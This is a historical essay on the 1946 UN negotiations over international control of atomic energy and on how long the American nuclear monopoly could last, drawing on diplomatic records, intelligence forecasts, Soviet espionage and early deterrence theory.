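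The best argument for Gromyko's plan is that it dealt with the most immediate danger first. Only one country had atomic bombs in 1946, and a slow transition to international control would have left the others facing them for years. The United States would also have given up less under a ban than it appeared to. Its arsenal was still tiny, and the Soviet draft did not require it to close Oak Ridge or Hanford. If another country had cheated, the United States would still have had the plants and experience to build more bombs.

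But a ban on weapons alone would also have let the Soviet Union legally build plants like Oak Ridge and Hanford without inspection. The Acheson–Lilienthal board had rejected even a ban backed by inspectors, and Gromyko's plan included no inspectors. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier conventions on weapons and the conduct of war that had failed, including one against poisoning wells.

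National punishment was even harder to defend. Acheson compared it with the control of opium, where the offenders are individuals whom governments can punish. A government that secretly built bombs would itself be the offender, and nobody could expect it to prosecute its own ministers and engineers.

Gromyko tried to answer this on 31 July. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said it was a misreading to think the Soviet plan relied only on national action, since the Security Council could impose sanctions. Sanctions helped against small countries, but the five permanent members could still have vetoed any against themselves. He added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control. Acheson also thought that inspection "as ordinarily conceived" made no sense for atomic energy, but he concluded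 that an international body would have to run the mines and plants, whereas Gromyko was asking other countries to rely on good relations.

American diplomats disagreed about how to answer the Soviet plan. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called the plan "thoroughly disingenuous" and thought it would win the Soviet Union moral leadership while obscuring the basic issue of inspection. Smith wanted to offer talks on all weapons, not just atomic ones. Doyle thought widening the subject was clearly unwise, and reported that a State Department office denied that the Soviet Union had gained any moral leadership.

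| | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A treaty creating the Authority, which surveys uranium and thorium and brings them under its control | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| What the United States gives up | Its bombs, control of its plants, and its know-how | Its bombs |
| When | Plants and information in stages; bomb production stops once control and penalties are in effect | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
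| What the Soviet Union gives up | Secrecy about its ore, control of its uranium and thorium, the right to make its own fissile material, and its veto over atomic punishments | The right to make bombs |
| When | Information about ore near the beginning, the rest in stages | When the treaty takes effect |
| Who checks | The Authority | Nobody at first; control to be worked out later |
| Who punishes | Countries acting under penalties fixed in the treaty, with no veto | Each government at home; the Security Council internationally, with the veto |

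### Henry Wallace and the "two cards"

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, attacked the sequence of steps in the American plan in a letter to Truman in July 1946. The letter became public in September. Wallace wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got, or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Wallace argued that the Americans were asking the Soviet Union to show both its cards at once, and would then decide whether to go on with the game.

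Baruch was furious, and he and Wallace met but could not agree. At a press conference on 2 October, Baruch said that Wallace's account of the plan was "misinformation or complete distortion", according to the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had created the deadlock.

Wallace was unfair on one point, his claim that Baruch had reserved to the United States the right to decide at every stage whether to continue. Baruch had said that the Authority's charter should fix the stages or lay down how to move from one to the next. He could also cite the General Assembly, which had told the commission to proceed by stages so that each success would build confidence for the next. He had little freedom to drop the stages, since any treaty would need the Senate's approval. In August, according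 to a record published by the State Department, he told his delegation that Senators Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg had been "most emphatic" about stages, and that the idea was deeply embedded in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

Wallace had the better argument about the order of the steps. The Soviet Union could not take back a map of its uranium once others had seen it. If the plan broke down after the survey, the Americans would have the map and their bombs, since they would stop production only when the whole system was effective.

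Baruch's later proposals did little to meet this concern. On 5 December he submitted a text for the commission's report, which Gromyko forwarded to Moscow (Gromyko, 1946, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*). Under this text, the commission would decide when each stage was complete and when the last one began. But the commission decided by majority vote, and most of its members usually sided with the United States. They could have outvoted the Soviet Union on whether it was time for the Americans to give up their bombs.

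### The talks from July to December

The commission's twelve members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council and Canada. According to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), a small sub-committee met five times in early July under Herbert Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs, and took no votes. Evatt then listed three questions the delegates had to settle: whether to negotiate a ban by itself or as part of a larger plan, what kind of controls that plan needed, and how control would relate to the United Nations.

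Evatt proposed avoiding the dispute over the veto by creating an agency through a separate treaty. He pointed out that nobody could remove the veto from the Charter without the consent of all five permanent members, because each could veto the amendment. Under the separate treaty, the agency would take its own decisions without a veto, while the Council kept its existing powers over threats to peace. The Soviet delegate suggested that the agency might not need the power to punish, since the Council could take any coercive measures. Evatt objected that if the Council also ran the controls, any permanent member could use its veto to exempt itself or a friendly state.

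By 31 July the delegates had made little progress on the political questions, so they asked their scientists whether effective control was possible. The scientists met almost daily in August. On 26 September their committee unanimously adopted a report in which it concluded that the available facts gave no reason to think control was "not technologically feasible". The Soviet scientist voted for the report with the reservation that most of its conclusions were hypothetical, because the committee had only limited information. His reservation was reasonable, since the Americans still kept most of the technical information secret. The scientists also stated that they had not considered whether control was politically feasible.

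From mid-October the delegates and their experts met about twice a week to work out what controls each stage of production would require. They concluded that inspectors with unrestricted access could prevent anyone from diverting ore from declared mines. But an international agency would have to manage enrichment and plutonium extraction plants, because nobody could yet measure the material going in and out accurately enough to be sure that none was missing. Detecting the secret assembly of a bomb would be "almost impossible", so controls had to stop anyone from building up unauthorised stocks of fissile material first. The commission accepted these findings and added that the agency did not have to own the mines. It agreed with the Acheson–Lilienthal board about dangerous plants, but moved further from the board's plan for ore than Baruch had in June.

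Baruch wanted a decisive vote. In early November, Acheson told Ross that he doubted Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on, and that he knew the British disagreed with Baruch. Acheson suggested a study of 30 to 90 days on what would follow from national or international control at each step of production, which might show on scientific grounds whether the two sides could still agree. He and his colleagues finally decided to let Baruch have his vote, but as a way to take stock of progress.

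A few days later Acheson repeated that the commission's report should be interim. Lindsay (1946), in *Memorandum of Conversation*, records that he and John Hancock, both on Baruch's staff, proposed that it set out the points of agreement, the principles the United States and its friends supported, and the Soviet and Polish position. That way the Soviet government would not have to oppose the American plan publicly and might find it easier to change its mind later. On 13 November the commission decided to report by the end of December, before several members gave up their seats.

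Baruch's text of 5 December was less accommodating. In it he asked the permanent members to agree not to use the veto to protect a country from the consequences of breaking the treaty. He also proposed stating that a ban on atomic weapons could not by itself ensure peaceful use. On 17 December Gromyko stopped taking part in the debate, saying that he needed more time to study the proposals. The commission approved their principles on 20 December.

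### The vote of 30 December

Gromyko returned on 30 December and, unusually, spoke in English. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that Gromyko made a significant concession by accepting that the control and inspection bodies should decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, had already said much the same. The Soviet Union was therefore no longer asking for a veto over the inspectors' daily work, only over the Security Council's decisions on punishment.

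*Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent that evening, lists three objections by Gromyko: that the report did not place control within the Security Council's system, that its clauses on the veto amounted to revising the Charter, and that a decision to ban atomic weapons should come first. He proposed going through Baruch's December text item by item. The Australians replied that he was asking the commission to throw away six months' work. Gromyko's demand for a ban first, which he had not dropped, was at least as important as the veto over punishments, though Kihss called the veto the only major point of disagreement.

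The Dutch delegate suggested voting separately on the veto clauses, which would have shown how much the members agreed on, but then dropped the idea. The commission adopted the report that afternoon by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Oskar Lange, the Polish delegate, explained that some passages lacked the agreement of the five great powers, though he acknowledged the "great work" on basic issues.

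Accounts differ on where and when this vote took place. The UN Atomic Energy Commission held it, not the Security Council, as both Kihss and the Australian cable confirm. The Department of Energy dates it to 31 December, probably because the finished report has that date. The commission's rules gave nobody a veto, though some accounts say that the abstentions amounted to one, and Poland had no veto in the Security Council either. The Soviet abstention mattered because the report went to the Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and because no system of control could work without Soviet participation.

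Newspapers also exaggerated when they wrote that the commission had adopted the Baruch Plan. It had adopted an interim report based on Baruch's principles, including his position on the veto. The delegates had still not settled the agency's detailed powers, its staffing and funding, its relations with governments and the United Nations, or the transition to full control, including the disputed question of stages. Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal" when he accepted Baruch's resignation in January.

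### How the talks lapsed

Gromyko told the UN Security Council on 14 February 1947 that the American proposals were one-sided and that the monopoly was an illusion. On 5 March, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he again insisted that the Americans stop making bombs and destroy their existing ones before anyone signed a treaty on control. He also said that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs. This objection was to the Authority itself, so it would have remained even if Baruch had given way on the veto.

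In June the Soviet government offered its own proposals for control, but the majority did not accept them. In a speech to the General Assembly, published as *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, a Soviet delegate later said that eighteen months of work had brought "no progress whatsoever".

The commission sent the UN Security Council two more reports. In 1948 the Council debated an American proposal to suspend the commission's work. That November the General Assembly approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with the Soviet Union opposed, and asked six governments to see whether any basis for agreement remained. The commission's chairman wrote to the Security Council on 29 July 1949, a month before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. In October the six governments reported that the differences were fundamental.

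## How long could the secret be kept?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The date seems to favour the Chicago scientists, who had expected the American monopoly to end by 1950, over Groves, who had expected it to last into the 1960s. But the scientists had predicted that other countries would work out the bomb for themselves, and Soviet spies had supplied a detailed description of the American one. Testing that prediction requires knowing when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without stolen information, which is much harder to establish.

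### Scoring the forecasts

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* compares many of the forecasts that Americans made before the Soviet test. Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces the forecasts of the Central Intelligence Agency and its British counterparts. The table compares some of these forecasts, and others from the documents of 1944 and 1945, with the actual date of the test.

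| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Implied date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 to 4 years | 1947–48 | Too early by about a year or more |
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | 3 to 4 years after the first demonstration | Mid-1948 to mid-1949 | Right to within weeks, at the upper end |
| Stimson's advisers | September 1945 | 4 to 20 years | 1949–65 | Right, at the lower end |
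| Atomic Scientists of Chicago | Autumn 1945 | 2 to 5 years | 1947–50 | Right |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 | Too late by two years |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years in complete secrecy | 1960–65 | Too late by 11 to 16 years |
| Seitz and Bethe | March 1946 | About 5 years | 1951 | Too late by about a year and a half |
| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950–53 | Too late by up to four years |
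| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | January 1951 | Too late by 16 months |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 | Probable date too late by nearly four years |

Stimson's advisers gave a range so wide that it could hardly have been wrong. Franck's committee made the most accurate estimate, partly by luck. Gordin argues that the physicists were not really right, because the obstacles that slowed the Soviet project most were the ones Groves had pointed to: a shortage of uranium, ruined industry and the needs of a poor civilian population. Gordin thinks Groves's mistake was to leave out Stalin, who could force the whole economy to serve the project and strip factories from occupied countries. Gordin's criticism of the physicists fits the Chicago statement, which, as *Time* quoted it, did not explain how a war-damaged country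 could match American industry and spending. It is less fair to Seitz and Bethe, who had considered each country's incentives, scientists, industry and access to uranium.

Groves gave three different forecasts in three months. In September 1945 he told a War Department meeting that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. If the two overlapped, the faster schedule would produce a bomb in about 1950. In October he told the House of Representatives five to twenty years, depending on how hard a country tried and how little it cared about security. It is still fair to judge him on the figure he gave the Senate in November, since the Soviet Union did work in complete secrecy, but that figure was much less accurate than the September forecast he had moved away from.

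Several leading scientists also moved away from short forecasts. Compton told a reporter in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote in April of that year that he did not expect a Soviet bomb "for a long time to come", and admitted at his security hearing in 1954 that this had been a bad guess. Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to give later dates. They knew how often the American project had nearly failed, and Groves also knew how much of the world's known uranium he controlled. None of them had good information about the Soviet Union, where the CIA had no agents.

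Gordin also points out that most forecasters were vague about what they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a useful stockpile, and people who gave that figure in 1945 were still giving it in 1947 and 1949. The table counts the years to the first test because that is the only date everyone can check. A country with one tested bomb cannot yet fight an atomic war, so the American advantage lasted longer than the monopoly. In October 1946, the CIA had allowed for this by predicting a Soviet stockpile in 1956, several years after the first bomb.

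### What the spies supplied

Soviet agents had been reporting on the bomb since 1941, when the British official John Cairncross passed on a secret British report that concluded a bomb was possible within a few years. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and for about a year nobody in Moscow acted on the report. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the Soviet project, read it in late 1942 and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, a history of the Soviet project, gives this account in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018).

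The most important information came from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked there with the British team, reported a troublesome property of plutonium that Soviet scientists could not yet have discovered because they had no samples. He also supplied a fairly detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage American physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, separately passed on information about the same bomb. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes later identified a fourth spy at the laboratory, an engineer called Oscar Seborer.

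Soviet intelligence collected reports on reactors and uranium plants as well as weapons. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of these reports, most of them American, in the secret police's safes after the war.

Yet the Soviet government did not hurry until the Americans used the bomb. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, and later told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Franck's committee had expected governments to hesitate until they knew a bomb would work. Stalin hesitated even though his spies had told him a great deal about the American project, including that a test was due in July.

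Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues about the stolen reports. He proposed promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and they did the work themselves, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a *Carnegie Quarterly* article on Holloway's book. They credited him with remarkable scientific intuition. Many of them learned only when the Soviet Union was collapsing that much of his insight had come from intelligence. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, did see Fuchs's description. His team was already working on its own design, but he and Kurchatov were under great pressure to finish quickly and decided it was safer to copy a bomb that had worked.

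The two men judged the value of the intelligence very differently. In 1943 Kurchatov told a senior official that it let his scientists bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem. Khariton said decades later that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Khariton was defending his colleagues' reputation, and Kurchatov was writing before Fuchs reached Los Alamos. But they could both be right, since knowing which methods the Americans had chosen would save a project from exploring the others, but the project would still have to do all the experiments for each chosen method.

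The Smyth Report helped in a similar way. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, writing with Graham Spinardi in *Knowing Machines*, thinks that the report and Fuchs's papers together gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. By August 1945 Kurchatov already knew much of what Smyth described, so he probably learned little from the report, which would have been far more useful to a country without spies. But because it was public, he could use it to show the general shape of the American effort to engineers and chemists who were not allowed to see the stolen papers.

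### The forecasts without spying

Any estimate of how much time Fuchs saved the Soviet project is a judgement, because it can't be tested. Historians commonly estimate that all Soviet espionage together saved one to two years. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the best estimates in Holloway's book are that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which implies a saving of about one and a half to three years. An old newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists gives about two years "according to some estimates", without attributing them.

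One reason to prefer the lower figures is that the Soviet project could not test a plutonium bomb until it had enough plutonium, and it had trouble making any. Kurchatov's original target was 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss it, and the first production reactor later had to be shut down for a year because of technical problems. In its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* of July 1948, the CIA reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. If the designers were waiting for plutonium, a stolen bomb design saved less time than it seems to have, because they could have spent some of the wait designing their own. Stolen information about reactors and plutonium chemistry would then have mattered more than the famous description of the bomb.

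A date much later than 1952, however, would be hard to defend. The Soviet Union produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1951. According to Holloway, if this material had been available sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have been the simpler uranium type that the Americans used on Hiroshima. Khariton's team would therefore have had another way to build a bomb even if they had failed to make the plutonium design work. Espionage may have helped the Soviet Union enrich uranium by 1951, though, because the spies had reported on enrichment too.

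Measured against 1951 or 1952, the forecasts rank differently. Bush and Conant were too early by at least two years, and Franck's committee by at least a year and a half. The Chicago scientists' upper figure, the autumn of 1950, was a few months to two years too early. Szilard's six years, the British date of January 1951, and the forecast by Seitz and Bethe become about right. Seitz and Bethe deserve the most credit because they had specified that the country would steal nothing. The CIA's most probable date, mid-1953, was six months to two and a half years too late. Its analysts did not believe that spying had helped the Soviet Union at all, so they too were in effect forecasting a project without it.

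Even allowing for spying, which can explain perhaps two or three years of his error at most, Groves's forecast of the first Soviet bomb was at least eight years too late. He knew more than any other forecaster about Soviet spying inside the Manhattan Project, but Gordin finds no sign that he took it into account.

### How the Soviet Union found its uranium

Groves had better reason to count on a Soviet shortage of uranium ore than on secrecy. According to Holloway, the Soviet government did not know in August 1945 where it would get uranium for its project, and had hardly prospected for any. It knew of some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and of the old Czech mine at Jáchymov, which seemed unlikely to produce much. Steury notes that the United States had ore containing 50 per cent uranium or more, while Soviet plants often had to use ore with 1 or 2 per cent.

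The first relief came from Germany in the spring of 1945, when a Soviet search party that included Khariton found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town called Neustadt. American troops had already removed 1,000 tons from another part of the future Soviet zone. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the 100 tons had saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor. It did not necessarily bring the bomb forward by a full year, but this single store, which the Americans had missed, may have saved Kurchatov nearly as much time as the lowest estimates for all the spying.

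In 1946 Soviet geologists found very large uranium deposits in the Soviet-occupied Erzgebirge, mountains on the Saxon side of the Czech border. Most of the uranium for the early Soviet project came from eastern Europe. Prospectors also found ore in Soviet Central Asia, where prisoners mined it. Holloway writes, according to a review in The New York Review of Books, that very few of these prisoners went free even after serving their sentences. Official Soviet figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the atomic project in some capacity, including about 200,000 mining in eastern Europe and over 100,000 prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. Together, these two groups were more than twice the size of the whole Manhattan Project workforce at its peak.

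Franck's committee had guessed that a country as large as the Soviet Union would have uranium somewhere. The committee was right in the long run, but in the 1940s Stalin depended mainly on ore from countries his army had occupied. Groves's survey of December 1945 had left out one of these sources, Saxony. Stalin was also willing to pay to mine the kind of poor deposits that Groves had discounted.

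Western analysts kept believing in a uranium shortage even when they had good evidence against it. In the winter of 1946–47 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending very pure calcium to the Soviet Union. The shipments soon reached 30 tons a month, while the whole United States was making 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and each month's shipments were enough to make as much as 60 tons of it. The CIA's analysts calculated this figure and saw that it was far more than Soviet mines could supply according to prewar geological surveys, but they trusted the surveys. Their report of June 1947 gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb.

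Willard Machle, the agency's head of scientific intelligence, complained after the Soviet test that the estimates of uranium had rested entirely on geological reasoning. But by then the analysts had learned about the foreign mines. In a note to an intelligence estimate of 1 July 1949, published by the National Security Archive, a State Department official put Soviet supplies at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 came from outside the country. He expected the Saxon deposits to run out within about a year, but they lasted for decades. He also had firm evidence of a Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors use, but hardly any evidence of reactors using graphite, on which Kurchatov was mainly relying.

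Denying ore to the Soviet Union probably delayed its bomb. Gordin thinks that Anglo-American control of uranium hampered the project significantly. The analysts were right that a shortage existed, but they wrongly treated it as permanent. Few people had ever looked for uranium, so a government willing to put hundreds of thousands of people to work searching for it was likely to find some.

### Nine physicists in Pennsylvania

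Soviet scientists had stolen papers to guide them, so their bomb cannot show how much a competent outsider could have worked out unaided. A group at the University of Pennsylvania came closer to testing this. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine young scientists there, led by the physicist William Stephens, tried in the autumn of 1945 to work out how the bomb functioned. Five were on the faculty and four were graduate students, the youngest aged 22. They had spent the war on radar, had never belonged to the Manhattan Project, and were not experts in the subjects they chose. They read the physics published before the war and the Smyth Report, gave each other seminars, and had a book ready for McGraw-Hill early in 1946.

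The group wanted to show that secrecy was futile. The head of their department wrote in the introduction that a physicist of any nationality could work out everything in the book, given time with the Smyth Report and the recent literature. McGraw-Hill's reviewers were less comfortable with the book. After a press conference in which the group denounced censorship, Stephens agreed to send the manuscript to the War Department.

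The reviewers at Los Alamos found that one chapter described, in simplified form, the principle of the Nagasaki bomb. The government kept that principle secret until 1951, and people in the atomic programme avoided even the word for it. If the censors asked the authors to cut a particular passage, the request would confirm that they had guessed correctly, so Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, recommended saying only that the manuscript did not involve the project's work.

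William Hutchinson, the project's declassification director, instead went to Philadelphia and accused the group of having seen secret reports. Stephens replied that one suspicious figure had come from Bohr, through *The New York Times*, and that the suspicious word was in the dictionary. Hutchinson would have accepted a rewritten passage, but Groves made the group remove it. Groves then declined to write the letter they wanted, saying that they were not under suspicion. After further trouble with the US Atomic Energy Commission, the book came out in late 1948 and received little attention.

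The episode is good evidence that competent physicists could work out the main ideas behind the bomb within months, using only a library. It is weaker evidence about building one, because the group had described a principle but had not done the years of experiments needed to make it work. Until the censors reacted, the group also had no way to know that the Americans had used the same principle. They had started from the Smyth Report, so they had some American help. William Parsons, a naval officer who had armed the Hiroshima bomb, suspected that they had tested their guesses on friends from Los Alamos and watched for a response. He called this "a most effective and unfair form of spying". Wellerstein reports no proof of it, but the group had taken no precautions that would rule it out.

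### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran a more careful test, to which Parsons's objection would not apply. Its managers wanted to know whether another country, an "Nth country", could design a bomb from public information alone. They chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. According to the National Security Archive, the three could use only unclassified sources and had to avoid all contact with secret work. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give an answer away with "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

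The managers expected the work to take a year. It took three, though the physicists worked on it only part-time. They had a rough design by the end of 1965 and submitted a finished one for a hypothetical test in April 1967. After they had briefed officials around the country, a member of the laboratory told them that their bomb would have worked, with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. The physicists had even chosen the more difficult type of bomb, partly because they found it more interesting, and two critics of the experiment remarked that a real government might have preferred quick results.

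In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department memorandum of December 1967, Fulton told colleagues that the result had fairly serious implications for arms control. It undermined any hope that secrecy about design could by itself keep new countries from the bomb. But it is weaker evidence about 1945, because the three physicists had Livermore's computers and could draw on two decades of publications about explosives, reactors and nuclear physics that did not exist when the monopoly began. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, who edited the report, suggested not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American doctoral physicists.

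They also did not have to make anything. The laboratory assumed that the Nth country already had workshops, explosives plants and a supply of plutonium. It estimated that most of the cost would be for the plutonium, with about $60 million for the reactor and processing plants and several hundred people to run them. Three people could design a bomb, which Los Alamos physicists had originally expected to be easy, but they could not have produced the fissile material, which had taken up most of the Manhattan Project's budget.

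### How far know-how set the pace

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that even weapon design depends on more than published or stolen information. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store in documents, and tacit knowledge, such as know-how in the strict sense, which has not been written down and perhaps cannot be.

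Their first evidence comes from Los Alamos, where the best physicists available badly underestimated the job. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that designing the bomb would be easy once someone had produced the plutonium. Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, who spent much of their time on practical problems such as casting explosives without cracks and making crucibles that molten metal would not attack.

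The Soviet copy involved similar trouble. Khariton's team needed four years after receiving Fuchs's papers, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Khariton first asked for 70 people, and an official wanted to know why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. The scientists knew little about production, so in 1948 the government had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer to run it.

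Britain is an even better case because, as well as papers, it had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote down what they remembered, with particular help from Fuchs, whose spying had not yet been discovered. The British programme still took five years, from 1947 to 1952, and needed more than 5,000 staff, although its planners had first hoped to manage with fewer than 400. But Soviet scientists finished faster with worse information, so the comparison also shows how much depended on money and priority. British officials outside the project refused to release skilled staff, and the country had less to spend on producing fissile material.

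MacKenzie and Spinardi mention some evidence against their own view. If tacit knowledge were indispensable, countries building a first bomb without experienced designers should often have failed, yet when they wrote, in the mid-1990s, every new country's first test appeared to have succeeded. North Korea's weak first explosion in 2006 has since broken that record. The failures they found were at Livermore, whose first two tests, in 1953, fizzled even though its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written. Those designers were trying new materials, so their failure does not show that a careful copy would have been equally hard. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concludes more modestly that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but seldom stops it. The Soviet programme fits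 this conclusion, since its engineers had to reinvent American practice and succeeded.

Groves was therefore right that spies could not carry the experience of American industry to Moscow, but wrong to think that Soviet engineers would need fifteen or twenty years to acquire their own. The scientists, by contrast, underestimated the time needed. The Chicago group thought a second country might need only two years, since it would know that a bomb was possible and could follow the routes in the Smyth Report. Gordin writes that no country has ever built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project took.

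### Whether theft supports the "no secret" argument

At least four people carried information out of the Manhattan Project's most secret laboratory, even though the project had armed guards, censors and a war to justify them. Anyone deciding whether national safety could rest on secrecy had to consider theft as well as the talent of foreign physicists, so the spying supported the scientists' case against relying on secrecy.

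But the theft undermines the reason most of the scientists gave. Seitz and Bethe had written that there was no essential secret to steal. If that had been literally true, the theft would have saved the Soviet Union no time, and Kurchatov would not have wanted the reports. A saving of one to three years, out of a total of four, is substantial, and it fits the more careful documents much better than the "no secret" slogan. Acheson's committee had estimated that disclosing theory might bring a rival's bomb forward by as much as a year, and the spies delivered much more than theory.

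Some other evidence supports the case for independent discovery. In 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich worked out that a bomb would need only a small quantity of fissile material, but the German invasion kept them from publishing their paper. British scientists had reached the same result the year before. Soviet scientists later developed hydrogen bombs with much less help. Fuchs did pass on early American ideas, but Holloway sees no sign that intelligence guided Andrei Sakharov's first workable design, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953. He concludes from a 1955 letter that the Soviet scientists also found the principle of their more powerful bomb themselves, although American tests had shown them that something of the kind was possible. They could have built an atomic bomb without Fuchs, though a little later.

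Earlier leaks also limited what secrecy could achieve after the war. In July 1946 Groves had the Pennsylvania physicists remove the principle of the Nagasaki bomb. Hutchinson explained that the War Department wanted potential enemies to have to work it out for themselves. But Khariton had already received Fuchs's description of that bomb in the second half of 1945. Censorship could still slow a country with no spies at Los Alamos, but the Soviet Union was the only rival that American planners thought capable of building a bomb soon.

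## Was international control the only answer?

The American monopoly lasted four years, so the scientists were right that it would be short. But that does not mean that only international control could protect anyone. A country that cannot stop its rivals from building bombs might still deter their use, make its own cities harder to destroy, or attack before the rivals are ready. All three were proposed in the first years after Hiroshima, often by people who agreed with the scientists that secrecy would soon fail.

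### Deterrence by retaliation

In *The Absolute Weapon*, Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) set out an early theory of deterrence, the idea that a government will not attack if it expects devastating retaliation. They worked at Yale's Institute of International Studies and circulated a draft in February 1946. General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, had a copy.

Bernard Brodie, a specialist in naval strategy who wrote the two military chapters, accepted most of what the scientists said about the weapon. He thought that one to ten bombs could destroy any city, that there was plenty of uranium for a weapon so powerful, and that rivals would know how to build bombs within five to ten years. He also saw no prospect of a defence. On the best day of the campaign against German V-1 flying bombs, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England. The four that reached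 London would have been far too many if they had been atomic bombs.

Brodie disagreed with the scientists about what an attacker would gain. Oppenheimer had written in November 1945 that atomic bombs were weapons "of aggression, of surprise, and of terror". Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. A government that expected to lose its own cities a few hours or days later would gain little by destroying the enemy's first, and even a guaranteed victory would not be worth the losses. Retaliation did not have to be certain, as long as there was a good chance of it. In the published version, which Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes, he added that it would be enough for the attacker to believe there was such a chance. He wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from now on it had to be averting them.

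The threat of retaliation works only if the victim's bombs survive the first attack. Brodie therefore wanted a separate retaliatory force, spread over many large reservations, with its bombs and its aircraft or rockets kept underground where possible. Its commander would have authority to act as soon as he established that atomic bombs were hitting the country, because orders from Washington might never arrive. Brodie also saw some value in a fleet armed with atomic bombs, since an enemy could not mark its position on a map. The United States sent its first submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles on patrol in 1960.

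Once both sides had such forces, a larger arsenal would add little. Brodie argued that if 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either country's economy, it would hardly matter that one side had 6,000. This partly answers the Franck committee's fear that an outgunned country would be tempted to strike first, because a country whose bombs are safe from attack has much less reason to panic about a rival's larger arsenal.

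Jacob Viner, an economist at the University of Chicago, had made a similar case in November 1945. According to Stanford University's outline of his paper, *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations*, he thought secrecy was already futile. He noted that everyone seemed to agree on the advantage of striking first, but he expected countries to spread out their bombs so that one attack could not destroy them all. He thought world government was unlikely because neither of the two dominant powers would give up its vital interests for it. He put his hopes in the United Nations and in conciliatory diplomacy between governments that all had reason to fear atomic war.

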